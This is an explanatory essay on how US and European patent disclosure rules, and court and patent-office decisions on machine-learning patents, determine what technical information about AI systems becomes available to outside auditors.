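# Patent Disclosure Rules as a Lever for AI Transparency

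## What must a patent disclose, and what does an auditor of an AI system need to know?

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until twenty years after the application date. In return, the inventor must publish a description good enough for others in the field to reproduce the invention. Lawyers call this exchange the patent bargain. The main alternative is the trade secret, where the owner publishes nothing and has legal protection only while the information stays secret.

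Artificial intelligence (AI) puts some strain on the patent bargain because developers often cannot fully explain how their models reach an answer. *Disclosing AI Inventions* (2021), an article by the US law firm Oblon, describes a debate over whether the public learns enough about AI inventions under the present rules to justify the exclusive right. That debate is mostly about what other engineers learn, but auditors have a different interest in patent documents. An auditor examines an AI system's behaviour, construction or risks and is someone other than its developer, such as a regulator, an academic team or a firm that a customer hires. Auditors are usually short of technical information, and a developer that wants a patent has to write a technical document to apply for it. How useful that document is to auditors depends first on what the rules require the developer to disclose.

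### Specification and claims

Two parts of a patent application matter here. The specification is the written description and drawings, which patent offices publish for anyone to read. The claims are numbered sentences that define what others may not make, use or sell. Suppose a company finds a way to train an image-recognition system with half the usual number of labelled pictures. Its specification might be thirty pages long and cover the problem, the method, some variations and a few test results. Its first claim would be a single sentence listing the steps of the method in fairly general language.

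The company would like that claim to be as broad as possible, but the specification has to teach enough to support everything the claim covers. Tying disclosure to the claim also limits what the company must disclose. According to *The Best Mode Requirement*, a chapter of the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) manual for examiners, applicants can leave out details that do not relate to the essence of the invention. So the company must disclose its training method, but not its customers, the rest of its product or the particular photographs behind its current release, unless a reader would need them to make the method work.

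### Three duties in the United States, one in Europe

In the US, courts read three separate disclosure duties into one sentence of section 112(a) of title 35 of the U.S. Code. It requires the specification to describe the invention, and how to make and use it, in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms", and to give the best way of carrying it out that the inventor has in mind.

Enablement is the duty to let the skilled person, an imagined reader with ordinary skill in the field, make and use the claimed invention without undue experimentation. Courts weigh a list of factors to decide what is undue, and even complicated experiments can be acceptable if people in the field ordinarily do them. According to the USPTO's chapter *The Enablement Requirement*, an applicant does not need a commercially finished product or proof that the invention is completely safe. Examples are optional, and some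 are "prophetic", which means that they give results the applicant predicts but has not obtained. The office wants applicants to use the past tense only for work they actually did, so a careful reader can sometimes identify prophetic examples from the verbs. The inventor does not need to have built the invention either. When Gordon Gould applied for a patent on a light amplifier, the core component of a laser, nobody had yet made one, and a US court held in 1987 that this alone was no reason to reject the application. An auditor who finds a system in a patent therefore cannot assume that the system exists.

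Written description is the duty to show that the inventor actually had the claimed invention, or was in "possession" of it, on the filing date. A claim can satisfy enablement and still fail this requirement. For example, an applicant might amend a claim to add a feature that any competent engineer could build but that appears nowhere in the original application. The USPTO's *Guidelines for the Examination of Patent Applications* present written description as what the inventor owes in exchange for the patent, and they let the inventor provide it in words, diagrams or formulas. The standard for software has traditionally been low. The guidelines quote a 1997 ruling, *Fonar v. General Electric*, in which the court reasoned that writing code is normally routine once the reader knows what the program has to do, so applicants did not have to supply flow charts or source code. The ruling concerned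 best mode, but the office also cites it for written description.

A patent applicant must disclose the best mode, meaning the best way of carrying out the invention that the inventor knew of when applying. In principle, this duty should be the most useful one to an outsider, because it forbids an inventor to publish the second-best version and keep the best one back. In 1987 a US court found a violation where the inventors of a laser had left out details of the brazing method they preferred for joining its parts. The duty is still law, but hardly anyone is now in a position to enforce it. Congress changed the law so that, from 16 September 2011, failure to disclose the best mode is no longer a ground for cancelling a patent or holding it invalid or unenforceable. Examiners can still reject an application for it, but the USPTO instructs them to assume that the applicant has complied unless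 they have evidence otherwise, and such evidence is normally in the inventor's own files. The office describes a proper rejection on this ground as "extremely rare". An applicant also has no duty to point out which of several versions is the best, or to add a better version that turns up before a later, related application.

European patent law has one main disclosure duty, while US law has three. Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires the applicant to disclose the invention "in a manner sufficiently clear and complete" for a skilled person to carry it out. Lawyers call this sufficiency of disclosure, and it corresponds closely to enablement in US law. According to *Sufficiency of disclosure*, a case-law summary from the European Patent Office (EPO), the office judges the application as a whole, including any examples, as of the filing date and in light of the skilled person's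 general knowledge. The applicant must disclose at least one way of carrying out the invention, and one way is enough only if it works across the whole range of the claim. European law has no best-mode duty, so a developer may describe a method that works and keep a better one secret.

### Who the skilled person is, and what the applicant can leave out

All of these duties depend on an imagined reader, the skilled person, whom Rodrigues (2026), of the intellectual property firm Inventa, calls "a legal fiction". An examiner or judge asks what someone with ordinary training in the field would have understood and been able to do on the filing date, without having to test the specification on a real engineer.

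A patent is written for a reader who already knows the field, so the applicant does not have to teach it. The USPTO goes further and prefers applicants to omit what is well known. In one case, the inventors of a method for loading heavy structures onto a frame had not mentioned that it requires a crane, and the court found no violation because people who move heavy loads know about cranes. This approach makes sense for patents, because if every pump patent had to explain metallurgy, the new part would be hard to find. The specification therefore describes how the invention differs from common practice.

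A patent applicant can name a standard kind of neural network and a standard training method in a few words, because an engineer can fill in the rest with reasonable choices. An auditor wants to know which choices the developer made, but the applicant has no reason to record them if any competent choice would do. If a method depends on an apparatus that readers cannot easily get, however, the applicant must also describe the apparatus in sufficient detail. Whether this rule covers private training data is one of the harder questions in applying patent disclosure rules to AI.

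### Publication, and the trade secret alternative

Under the US statute, reprinted in the USPTO's manual, the patent office keeps an application confidential and then publishes it promptly after 18 months. Similarly, the EPO's *Procedure up to grant* says the European office publishes as soon as possible after 18 months from the filing date or the priority date, which is the date of an earlier application for the same invention that the applicant relies on. The applicant can ask for earlier publication. According to the EPO's *European Patent Guide*, the published document contains the description, claims and drawings as filed, plus an abstract.

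The office can publish an application before deciding whether to grant a patent, so a developer may disclose its method and never get a patent for it. In the United States, under the provision in the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, an applicant can ask at filing to keep the application unpublished if it certifies that it has not sought and will not seek protection for the invention in a country that requires publication at 18 months. The public then sees the text only if the office grants the patent. A developer that also wants patent rights in Europe cannot use this option.

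US law also bars applicants from adding new matter after filing, so a specification published today describes the invention as the inventor understood it at least a year and a half ago.

A trade secret requires no registration. *Why Trade Secrets Matter to SMEs*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), explains that the information must have commercial value because it is confidential, and the holder must take reasonable steps to keep it so. According to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, protection has no time limit unless someone else discovers the information, or acquires it legally, and makes it public. A trade secret gives no protection against a competitor who works out the same thing independently or takes the product apart to see how it works, and that competitor may patent the invention. The US patent office's page *Trade Secret Policy* notes that a patent can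 protect against independent discovery and frees the owner from having to guard the secret. Companies often patent one part of a product and keep the rest secret.

### How training works

Knowing what goes into a model makes it easier to see what its developer could disclose. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The developer first chooses an architecture, meaning the kinds of layers in the model, their sizes and how they connect. The weights usually start as random numbers, so at first the model's answers are no better than guesses.

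Training replaces the random numbers with useful ones. Oblon uses the example of a collection of fruit pictures with the correct label on each: apple, orange or banana. The model guesses a label, the training program measures how wrong the guess was, and the program changes the weights a little so as to reduce the error. It does this again with more pictures until the error stops falling. In the simplest version, the rule for each weight is

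new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

where the slope is the amount by which the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the batch size sets how many pictures the program looks at before taking one. Both are hyperparameters, which the developer picks and the training program does not learn. Large language models work on the same principle. Their first round of training uses the next piece of text in a document as the "label", and later rounds push the model towards answers that people or other programs rate highly.

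*Shedding light on the black box*, a sponsored article in the trade magazine Managing IP, sorts the developer's choices into the model and its architecture, the training data and procedure, and accompanying settings such as hyperparameters. It treats each group as a possible gap in a patent's disclosure. Nobody chooses the weights, however. Oblon makes this point by separating the algorithm, which people write and can set out in formulas or a flow chart like any other software, from the model that training produces. A printed table of the model's weights would mean little even to an expert. Interpretability researchers have become better at working out what parts of a network do, but they need a running copy of the model to do it. A developer that trains twice with the same recipe but different random starting values will normally get two different sets of weights, and the two models may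 disagree on hard cases.

### What an auditor may want

Lawyers who write about algorithmic transparency tend to start with the people a system affects. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) separates three audiences for disclosure: the people about whom a system makes decisions, such as loan applicants; the general public, which wants to know whether the decisions are good; and competitors. These groups overlap, but they need different information. A patent specification suits competitors best, because the law requires it to be written for a reader who wants to build something.

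Cofone and Strandburg would have public disclosure begin with error rates and how errors are distributed across groups of people. If the pattern looks bad, the system's operator should have to explain it and perhaps disclose more. They argue that regulators can usually also require disclosure of the training data's characteristics and the key design parameters without harming innovation. Their argument is legal and economic and does not rest on a trial of such a rule. A developer that regards the make-up of its dataset as its main advantage would surely contest it.

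An auditor of a large general-purpose model may want more than this. A fairly full list looks like the following.

| What the auditor gets | Audit questions it serves |
| --- | --- |
| Query access: the ability to send inputs and see the outputs | How does the system behave? Does it make more mistakes about some groups than others? |
| Weights | What can the model do that ordinary queries fail to bring out? What happens if someone retrains it to remove its safeguards? |
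| Training data and its sources | Where does a bias come from? Did the developer use private or copyrighted material? Did the test questions get into the training set? |
| Training procedure, including architecture and hyperparameters | Which of the developer's choices caused a fault, and will the next model have it too? |
| Evaluation results | What did the developer test before release, and does someone else get the same results? |
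| Known failures | What did the developer know, and when? |
| Deployment details: purpose, users, filters, human review | Who could come to harm, and what would stop a mistake before it reached them? |
| Changes since release | Do earlier findings still hold for the version now in use? |

Few audits need the information in every row of the table. Cofone and Strandburg open with a tool that Amazon built to screen job applicants' CVs, which systematically disadvantaged women. An outsider with query access alone could have found that problem by submitting pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's sex and comparing the results. The outsider would need the training data to explain the problem. They would need deployment details, above all how much weight recruiters gave to the tool's recommendations, to find out whether anyone was denied a job because of it. If Amazon had retrained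 the tool in response, the outsider would have to repeat all of the tests.

Query access serves the most purposes for the effort it takes, but it only uncovers failures that the auditor thinks to look for. That is the main reason to want the weights, since an auditor with a working copy can run the model without limits, look at its internal activity and retrain it. Evaluation results and known failures are the easiest to disclose because the developer already has them, but the auditor has to trust the developer's account or repeat the tests.

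A patent examiner asks whether a skilled reader could, on the filing date, have used the specification to build something that falls within the claims, and almost any working version will do. In a 1991 case about a genetically altered cell, a US court accepted the patent's description even though no scientist could have exactly duplicated the inventors' cell, because the test did not require exact duplication. Suppose two companies follow one specification for a CV-screening model, each using its own collection of past applications. Both models might fall within the claim yet turn down different people. The examiner would be right to accept the specification, but an auditor examining one of those models needs to know whom the version running this week turns down.

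## How much must a US patent say about a machine-learning invention?

US law has no separate disclosure standard for machine learning. Examiners and judges apply the general enablement and written description requirements, using tests that courts developed mostly in disputes over drugs, antibodies and ordinary software. How much a developer has to write depends heavily on the wording of the claim. A developer that claims an ordinary use of a known kind of model can write very little about the model itself, but one that claims a new training method, or a result without limiting how to reach it, has to explain much more.

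### Applying the Wands factors

The enablement rule forbids "undue" experimentation, and the usual test for what is undue comes from *In re Wands*, a 1988 appeal about antibodies for detecting hepatitis B. To repeat the invention, a reader had to produce many cell lines and screen them for the few that made suitable antibodies. The patent office thought this was too much work. The court disagreed, because people in the field expected to do such screening and the specification explained how.

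Sterne Kessler, a US intellectual property firm, lists the eight Wands factors in a March 2026 article on AI disclosure. They are easier to follow with a concrete claim. Take again the company that can train an image-recognition system with half the usual number of labelled pictures. Suppose its claim covers these steps: train a neural network on a small labelled set, let the network guess labels for a large unlabelled set, keep the guesses whose confidence score is above a cut-off, and train again on both sets until the network is as accurate as one that learned from twice as many labelled pictures. The specification reports tests on photographs of animals and street signs. (Researchers have used methods like this for years, so a real claim might fail for lack of novelty, but that is a separate question from disclosure.)

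| Wands factor | How it applies to the company's claim |
| --- | --- |
| Breadth of the claim | Very broad: any neural network, any kind of picture, and a promise about accuracy |
| Nature of the invention | A training procedure whose success depends on the user's data |
| State of the prior art | Helps the company, because researchers have published a great deal on training image classifiers |
| Level of skill in the field | Also helps, because the skilled person knows the standard tools well |
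| Predictability | Mixed: an engineer can be sure the training will run, but not that it will reach the promised accuracy on a new kind of picture |
| Direction from the inventor | Depends on whether the specification explains how to compute the confidence score and where to set the cut-off |
| Working examples | Two, animals and street signs |
| Quantity of experimentation | The number of training runs a reader would need before the method worked on something else, such as chest X-rays |

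Examiners weigh the factors together, and here the answer depends on how far the company's claim goes beyond what it has tested. If the specification explains how to find a good cut-off for a new kind of picture, and an engineer could do this for X-rays in a few dozen ordinary runs, the claim probably passes. If the cut-off for animals fails on X-rays and the specification offers no way to find another, the engineer would need to do a research project to find one, and the claim is at risk of rejection.

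The company could disclose more, for example by adding X-ray tests before it files. It could also claim less, by limiting the claim to photographs of animals and street signs or deleting the promise about accuracy. A narrower claim would cover less of the market but wouldn't require the company to reveal more. Enablement ties the amount of disclosure to the scope of the claim, so an applicant can often keep something out of the specification by leaving it out of the claim.

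### Amgen and the "full scope" puzzle

The Supreme Court dealt with a much larger gap between claim and disclosure in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). The two companies sell competing antibody drugs that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Amgen claimed every antibody that binds to certain spots on the protein and blocks it. Its specification gave the amino-acid sequences of 26 such antibodies, but the claimed class might have included millions. To find the others, Amgen told readers to generate antibodies in the laboratory and test which ones worked, or to take one that worked, swap some of its amino acids for similar ones and test the result. The justices unanimously found that both methods amounted to trial and error and that the claims were invalid.

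The Court's rule was "the more one claims, the more one must enable". Goodwin's *Supreme Court Affirms Amgen Patents’ Invalidity in Closely Watched Enablement Case* (2023) explains that a specification may still call for a reasonable amount of experimentation. An applicant may also be able to claim a whole class by disclosing a general quality that reliably lets a skilled person make and use every member.

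Machine-learning claims often define the invention by what it does, as Amgen's did. A claim to "a neural network trained to detect tumours in chest scans with at least 95% sensitivity" covers every architecture and training set that reaches that sensitivity. If the specification describes one such network and leaves the reader to train others and measure their sensitivity, it looks a lot like Amgen's first method. A developer is in a much better position if it has found something that makes the whole class work, such as a change to the error measure that has the same effect in any network. It would then have to explain that change properly, but not every network that could use it.

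*Amgen* may not have changed much. Baker Botts, another law firm, reads the later decisions of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, as following long-established principles with new emphasis on "full scope". In one of them, *US Synthetic v. International Trade Commission* (2025), the court found that the patent adequately enabled its claims to a type of diamond compact used in drilling.

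The phrase "full scope" also has a logical problem, which Masur and Ouellette (2025) describe in *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*. A patent usually covers any device that contains the invention, including devices that add new elements to it, so its scope is effectively infinite. The image company's claim covers its training method even when someone runs it in a car, on a chip not yet designed, or with a network a thousand times larger. No specification could teach all of that. Yet a patent that covered only the exact thing the inventor built would be nearly worthless, because competitors could avoid it with a trivial change. Masur and Ouellette argue that the Supreme Court left this problem unresolved in Amgen.

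The puzzle is hardest for technology that appears after the filing date. *Patent Disclosure and After-Arising Technologies* (2025), by the same two professors, discusses a patent on two blood-pressure drugs "in combination". When the owner filed, the only known way to combine the drugs was to mix them. Scientists later learned to join them with weak chemical bonds, and the Federal Circuit upheld the patent in 2025 even though it covered the new form. *In re Hogan* (1977) had already established that a patent's validity does not depend on whether its specification enables later technology.

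Masur and Ouellette agree that a claim that was fully enabled on the filing date should stay valid, but they would have it cover a later version only if a skilled person with the specification and the new technology could make that version without undue experimentation. One reader objected that this would let anyone who improves an invention avoid infringement, for example by adding an eraser to a patented pencil. The objection seems weak, because adding an eraser takes no undue experimentation, so the patent would still cover the improved pencil.

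A developer that filed a broad claim to a neural-network training method in 2016 could not have described the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, because researchers did not publish it until 2017. The claim might still cover a transformer that a company trains with the method today. Because machine learning changes so quickly, an outsider who learns that a patent covers a current system cannot assume that the specification describes that system's architecture.

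### Three appeals at the patent office

Applicants can appeal an examiner's rejection of their claims to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB). Sterne Kessler uses three of these appeals to show how much disclosure the board requires.

In *Ex parte Kirti* (May 2021), the applicants claimed machine-learning models, trained on a subset of users, that decide whether a person belongs to a particular group of users. The examiner objected that the specification did not supply the algorithm or show how it performed this function. The board reversed the rejection because the specification gave the type of model, the training method, the inputs and the desired outputs, and the board thought a skilled person could work out the remaining details. It reasoned that this person could pick any suitable model, "e.g., a neural network or a linear regression", because the ways of training such models are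 well known.

This makes sense as patent law, but it leaves a large gap for an auditor. A specification that satisfies the written description rule in this way might not disclose whether the developer uses a linear regression or a neural network. An outsider can read off which inputs matter most from the weights of a linear regression, which has one for each input, but not from those of a neural network, which may have millions.

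The applicants in *Ex parte Allen* (December 2021) sought to patent a method for tidying patients' medication records. Language-processing software found mentions of drugs, built a list for each patient and used a scoring system to decide whether to remove drugs from it. The specification did not explain how the system produced or compared the scores, and it left the weights to an expert or to "a machine learning process, or the like". The board upheld the rejection because describing the desired result does not show how the inventor achieved it. Unlike the models in *Kirti*, which were conventional parts of a larger method, the scoring in *Allen* was the inventive step. It was also the step that an auditor of a medical system would most want to examine, since a wrong score could take a drug off the list while the patient was still taking it.

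*Ex parte Lev* (June 2024) concerned enablement. The applicants claimed a way to find unusual records in data without labelled examples of unusual records. Their method used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces artificial data and a competing network is trained to tell it from real data. The examiner listed 18 things missing from the specification, including loss functions (the formulas that measure error during training), pseudocode, parameters and weights, the architecture's layout, and an analysis of whether training would settle and stay stable. GANs are notorious for failing to settle, so the lack of a stability analysis was a real gap. The specification also had no working examples.

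The applicants replied that they needed to disclose only their new way of manipulating the data, since GANs were well known. The board accepted that the field was mature, with more than 10,000 results on Google Scholar, and that its practitioners were highly skilled, both of which favoured the applicants. It still upheld the rejection, noting that the applicants had described the task as "extremely complex" in their specification.

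Sterne Kessler treats the 18 items almost as a checklist for future applications. Such a checklist would help outsiders, because the items overlap with the training details an auditor might ask for. But the list records what one specification lacked, and an applicant who supplied a few of the items and two good working examples might well have succeeded. PTAB decisions also do not bind later panels unless the office designates them as precedential.

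*Kirti* and *Lev* differ on how far applicants can rely on the skilled person's knowledge. This is partly because *Kirti* concerned written description and *Lev* concerned enablement, but the role of the model explains more of the difference. Almost any classifier would have worked in *Kirti*, whereas the method in *Lev* depended on getting an unreliable kind of network to work on a hard problem.

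In *Lev*, the board wanted enough instruction to build the network. It did not ask the applicants to explain why a finished network flags one record and not another, and US law has never required such an explanation. Seymore (2019) points out in *Patenting the Unexplained* that an inventor need not understand how or why an invention works, only how to make and use it. Lawyers' common description of AI as a "black box" can mislead here because a developer can satisfy every disclosure duty for a model whose decisions nobody can explain.

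Examiners also pay little attention to the quality of the test results in a specification. According to the law article *Examining Patent Disclosures*, disputes typically arise when an applicant has given no support for part of a claim, while scientific peer reviewers routinely find faults in the support itself, such as a flawed method or bad data analysis. If the image company had accidentally included some of its test pictures in the training set, which would inflate its accuracy figures, a good peer reviewer might ask about it, but a patent examiner probably would not.

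### Recent rulings from the Federal Circuit

The Federal Circuit has ruled on enablement for a claim that mentions machine learning, but the ruling gives little guidance on AI. In *In re Starrett* (2023), a self-represented inventor had applied for a patent on maintaining "augmented telepathic data". His main claim had 47 "or" clauses and covered more than 140 trillion versions of the invention. One alternative involved a machine-learning task that recovers images, sounds or feelings from signals in the body. The court applied the Wands factors, cited Amgen, and upheld the rejection because "much is claimed, and little is enabled".

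An article on the blog PatentNext concludes that the machine-learning element lacked enablement, but concedes that the judges did not specifically address that element. They quoted it as part of the claim and then faulted the claim as a whole. The opinion is also nonprecedential, so it does not bind later courts. Its most useful point for developers is the court's response to the inventor's argument that his components were well known. The court said this was relevant but not sufficient, because he still had to explain the new functions he wanted them to perform.

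The Federal Circuit was firmer about this in *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (2026), which concerned a method of treating a drug-resistant lung cancer with a daily "unit dosage", meaning an amount calculated to produce the desired effect in a patient. A jury had awarded Wyeth $107.5 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict for lack of enablement, and the Federal Circuit agreed in July 2026. Wyeth's specification described laboratory tests on three compounds and gave a projected daily range of 1 to 1,000 milligrams without explaining where it came from. It left the choice of dose to the skilled person. Wyeth's own witnesses agreed that the disclosed ranges exceeded what patients could tolerate for at least two of the compounds.

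The court accepted that applicants may leave out what is well known, but it called this "a rule of supplementation, not a substitute for a basic enabling disclosure". It also relied on Wyeth's own specification, which described dosing as varying with the patient, the compound and the severity of the disease. That made it hard to argue that finding the dose was routine. The applicants in *Lev* had also weakened their case with their own words.

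Specifications for machine-learning inventions can contain passages much like Wyeth's. An applicant might write that the learning rate can be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.1, that the network can have from two to two hundred layers, and that the skilled person will select suitable values. If the claim also requires a particular level of performance, a court could treat those ranges the way Wyeth's doses were treated. *CAFC Affirms Lack of Enablement Ruling Due to Gaps in Specification* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the decision is precedential, so defendants can rely on it in AI cases.

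The comparison has limits, because drug dosing is an unpredictable field where mistakes hurt people, while a program can try several hundred settings of a small model overnight. Such a search is ordinary work for an engineer, which is one reason some lawyers see no need to change the enablement rule for AI. That reason is weaker for the largest models, where a single training run can cost many millions of dollars. Wyeth also lost largely because it had limited its claims to doses for patients. A machine-learning applicant can avoid much of the problem by leaving the performance figure out of the claim.

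Another 2026 ruling, *Satius v. Samsung*, affects claims that list alternatives. The patent covered an apparatus for transmitting "electric or electromagnetic signals over air", and the parties agreed that sending electric signals over air is impossible. Hooper's *After Satius, Patent Owners Should Audit Their Claims for the Impossible* (2026) summarises the October decision as holding that a whole claim fails if its own words recite something impossible. IP Update's *Clearing the air* (2026) adds that the claim can fail even when the other alternatives work.

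Lawyers often write machine-learning claims with long lists, such as "supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning". If one item on the list could never work with the claimed method, the patent owner now risks losing the claim. A version that merely happens not to work is less of a risk, because the Federal Circuit said in *Wyeth* that such failures do not necessarily invalidate the claim, although they count against the patent when there are many of them. Applicants will probably react to *Satius* by shortening their lists, which would make claims more accurate but add nothing to the specification.

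Patent owners still win some of these cases. In April 2026, the same court reversed a judge's decision to throw out a jury verdict in *Teva v. Eli Lilly*. The judge had found that three headache patents lacked adequate written description and enablement (Alston & Bird, *Patent Case Summaries April 22, 2026*, 2026).

### Best mode and the developer's preferred settings

None of these tests requires the developer to disclose its best version. Suppose the image company tried 200 combinations of learning rate, batch size and cut-off, and one was clearly better than the rest. Disclosing any combination that works is enough for enablement. But if the inventor considered that one the best way to carry out the method on the filing date, the best-mode duty could require the specification to include enough detail for a skilled reader to use it. The same reasoning could apply to a preferred mix of training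 data, if the mix matters to the claimed method.

Even if it were fully enforceable, the duty would have gaps beyond the leniency towards software in *Fonar*. It covers only what the inventor knows, and in *Glaxo v. Novopharm* (1995) the Federal Circuit refused to count what other people at the inventor's company knew. In a large AI laboratory, the researchers who invent a training method may not be the engineers who later find its best settings.

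Before 2011, the best-mode duty had force because a company sued for infringement could use a breach of it to have the patent claim held invalid. The company could demand the inventor's records and look for a preferred version missing from the specification. The America Invents Act of 2011 removed this defence. It also created post-grant review, in which anyone can challenge a new patent at the patent office on almost any ground of invalidity, but not best mode.

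The old best-mode defence would have suited machine learning unusually well. Developers often use software that automatically logs the settings and score of every training run, so a defendant could have sorted the log by score and compared the top entry with the specification. Defendants in US patent suits now have no reason to do this to prove a best-mode violation.

### Eligibility

US courts also do not allow patents on abstract ideas, however well the applicant describes the invention. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), they have asked whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds something inventive beyond that idea. Many software patents have failed this test.

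The Federal Circuit addressed the patent eligibility of machine-learning inventions in *Recentive v. Fox* (April 2025). Recentive's patents covered using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show in which cities. The specification allowed for "any suitable machine learning technique". According to Liao (2025), the court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not eligible "without disclosing improvements to the machine learning models to be applied".

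In *Kirti*, the applicants could write little about their models because any conventional model would do. After *Recentive*, a statement to that effect in the specification is evidence that the claim covers only generic machine learning. To be safe on eligibility, a developer has to describe an improvement to the model or its training. Once it claims that improvement, *Allen* and *Lev* require it to explain how the improvement works. Together, the eligibility and disclosure rules push developers to disclose substantive technical detail. But a developer can avoid both by not filing, and doubts about eligibility are a common reason for keeping a method secret.

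The patent office has since relaxed its own approach to eligibility. *Ex parte Desjardins* concerned an application from Google DeepMind researchers that addressed neural networks' well-known tendency to forget an old task when they learn a new one. Their method works out how important each weight is to the old task and restricts changes to the important ones while the network learns the new task. A PTAB panel had, on its own initiative, rejected the claims as an abstract idea. In September 2025, a review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, withdrew that rejection. It pointed to passages in the specification about how the method preserves earlier knowledge and saves storage, and treated these as an improvement to the model itself.

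The review panel also wrote that novelty, obviousness and the disclosure rules in section 112 are the traditional and proper tools for limiting patents. Judge Pauline Newman of the Federal Circuit had made a similar argument two years earlier, in a 2023 dissent in *Realtime Data v. Array Networks*, which PatentNext discusses. She wrote of a data-compression patent, "This is properly an enablement case." If examiners and courts followed this view, they would have to use the disclosure rules to limit patents in many cases where they now use eligibility, and examiners would have more reason to ask developers how their models work.

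So far this has happened only in part, and only at the patent office. The claims in *Desjardins*, the case where the panel announced the policy, stayed rejected for obviousness rather than inadequate disclosure. The office followed up with eligibility memos. In August 2025 it reminded examiners not to treat a computation as a mental step if no human mind could practically perform it, and to reject a claim in a close case only if it is more likely than not ineligible. In December 2025 it invited applicants to submit sworn declarations with evidence of eligibility, and it announced that it would revise its manual to reflect *Desjardins*. These declarations could be somewhat useful to outsiders, since the public can read the file of a published application, but applicants cannot use them to repair a thin specification because of the bar on new matter.

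Disclosure has received much less attention than eligibility. As of April 2026, the USPTO's list of current AI guidance had many entries on eligibility. Its entries on section 112 were general sections of the manual and training slides on claims that define a computer program by its function. The list had nothing specific to training data, hyperparameters or weights. The most relevant section of the manual requires an applicant who claims a function performed by a computer program to describe how the computer performs it, usually as an algorithm. It is not enough that a skilled programmer could write some program with the same effect. The board rejected the claims in *Allen* for much the same reason.

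Courts do not have to follow the patent office on eligibility, and they still apply the test. In *Constellation Designs v. LG* (April 2026), the outcome depended on whether a claim covered a result or a concrete way of achieving it, according to Coviello in *Federal Circuit Patent Watch*. Suing on a doubtful patent can also be expensive. In September 2026, IP Update reports, the Federal Circuit told a trial judge to reconsider whether a gaming company should pay its opponent's legal fees, because the company had sued despite warnings that its patent might be ineligible. A developer that wants an enforceable patent therefore still has to satisfy *Recentive*, whatever the examiner would accept. In practice, the specification has to explain what is wrong with existing models and how the new method changes the training to fix it. This explanation is likely to be the most informative part of the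 specification for an outside reader.

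## How much do European, Chinese and Japanese rules require?

Companies often file the same invention in several countries, and an application that satisfies a US examiner can fail elsewhere. The European Patent Office applies its ordinary sufficiency rule to machine-learning patents case by case, and has refused or revoked several because the applicant did not explain the model or its training well enough. China has had disclosure rules specifically for AI models since January 2026. Japan instructs its examiners mainly through worked examples.

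### Blood pressure and brain injury

An applicant can challenge an EPO refusal before the office's Boards of Appeal. One such appeal, *T 0161/18* (2020), concerned an invention that uses a pressure curve measured at the periphery of the body, such as the wrist, to estimate how much blood the heart pumps. A neural network converts that curve into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, and a further calculation gives the heart's output.

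The applicant, an Austrian research company, wrote very little about the training except that the data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, body types and states of health, so that the network would not become too specialised. It did not say which data were suitable or describe even one suitable dataset. The board held that a skilled person could not repeat the training and therefore could not carry out the invention.

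An engineer could probably guess that the network needs pairs of curves, one from the wrist and one from the aorta, recorded in the same patients. The application did not explain the next steps, such as how many patients to record or how to prepare the curves, and the board did not say which of these gaps mattered. Hagel, in *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*, points out that the examiners had refused the application only for lack of inventive step, and the board added the disclosure objection. The applicant asked for a decision on the file without answering that objection, so nobody argued that the disclosure was sufficient. According to the intellectual property firm Keltie, the US patent office raised no similar objection to the corresponding US application.

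The missing training details also counted against the applicant on inventive step, the European requirement that an invention not be obvious. The applicant argued that its network gave a precise result with modest computing effort. The board refused to count this as an improvement over earlier methods because the applicant had not explained, in either the claim or the description, how the training would achieve it. Without that improvement, the network was only an alternative to a known calculation, and researchers had published a neural network for the same conversion in 2001.

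Two years later, the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1191/19* (2022) dealt with therapy-planning software that predicts how well a particular patient will respond to cognitive exercises, for example during rehabilitation after a brain injury. The software used meta-learning, which here meant that two classifiers each produced candidate predictions and another model learned how to combine or choose between them.

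The applicant left out more information this time. It gave no example of training or validation data, no minimum number of patients and no set of relevant patient characteristics. It also omitted the classifiers' rules, the layout of the neural networks, their activation functions (the formulas that turn a unit's input into its output) and when training should stop. The board described the disclosure as "more like an invitation to a research programme".

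The applicant argued that meta-learning was already well known when it filed in 2008. To support this, it sent the board a list of publications, without copies or an explanation of what they showed. Even if better prepared, this defence would have been risky. The board had compared the claim with a general paper on meta-learning and found that the claim only restated the paper's scheme in abstract terms for a new field. An applicant that relies on a well-known method to fill gaps in its description may be admitting that the method was obvious. US developers face a similar dilemma after *Recentive*.

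### Furnace linings and the "research programme"

*T 1669/21* (2024), from the EPO Boards of Appeal, was the first decision in which a patent owner properly contested these points. Steelworks hold molten metal in vessels lined with heat-resistant bricks, which wear away. The patent covered a method of predicting this wear with a "computational model" built from a large collection of data: the materials and thickness of the lining, the temperature and composition of the metal and slag, treatment times, how workers fill and empty the vessel, and "metallurgical parameters". The opponent, Vesuvius, had persuaded the EPO to revoke the patent in an opposition, the procedure for challenging a patent soon after grant.

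The description had no worked example. One dependent claim mentioned a neural network, but the patent owner never described its layout, how its units worked or how to train it. In *T 161/18* the applicant had at least specified the network. The patent owner replied that machine learning had advanced so much since then that building a suitable model was now common knowledge, citing textbooks and a free software library. The board thought this evidence helped the other side, because the books described many kinds of model but none explained which kind suits furnace wear.

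The board then assumed that an engineer could choose a model, and found the inputs just as vague. Each item in the claim was a category that could contain many measurements. Temperature changes during production, so the engineer would have to decide whether to feed the model the whole temperature curve, the starting and final values, or an average. The owner answered that training would resolve this by giving little weight to irrelevant inputs. The board accepted this for the sake of argument but pointed out that training cannot compensate for a missing important input. Without a tested example, nobody could tell whether the list covered the most important causes of wear.

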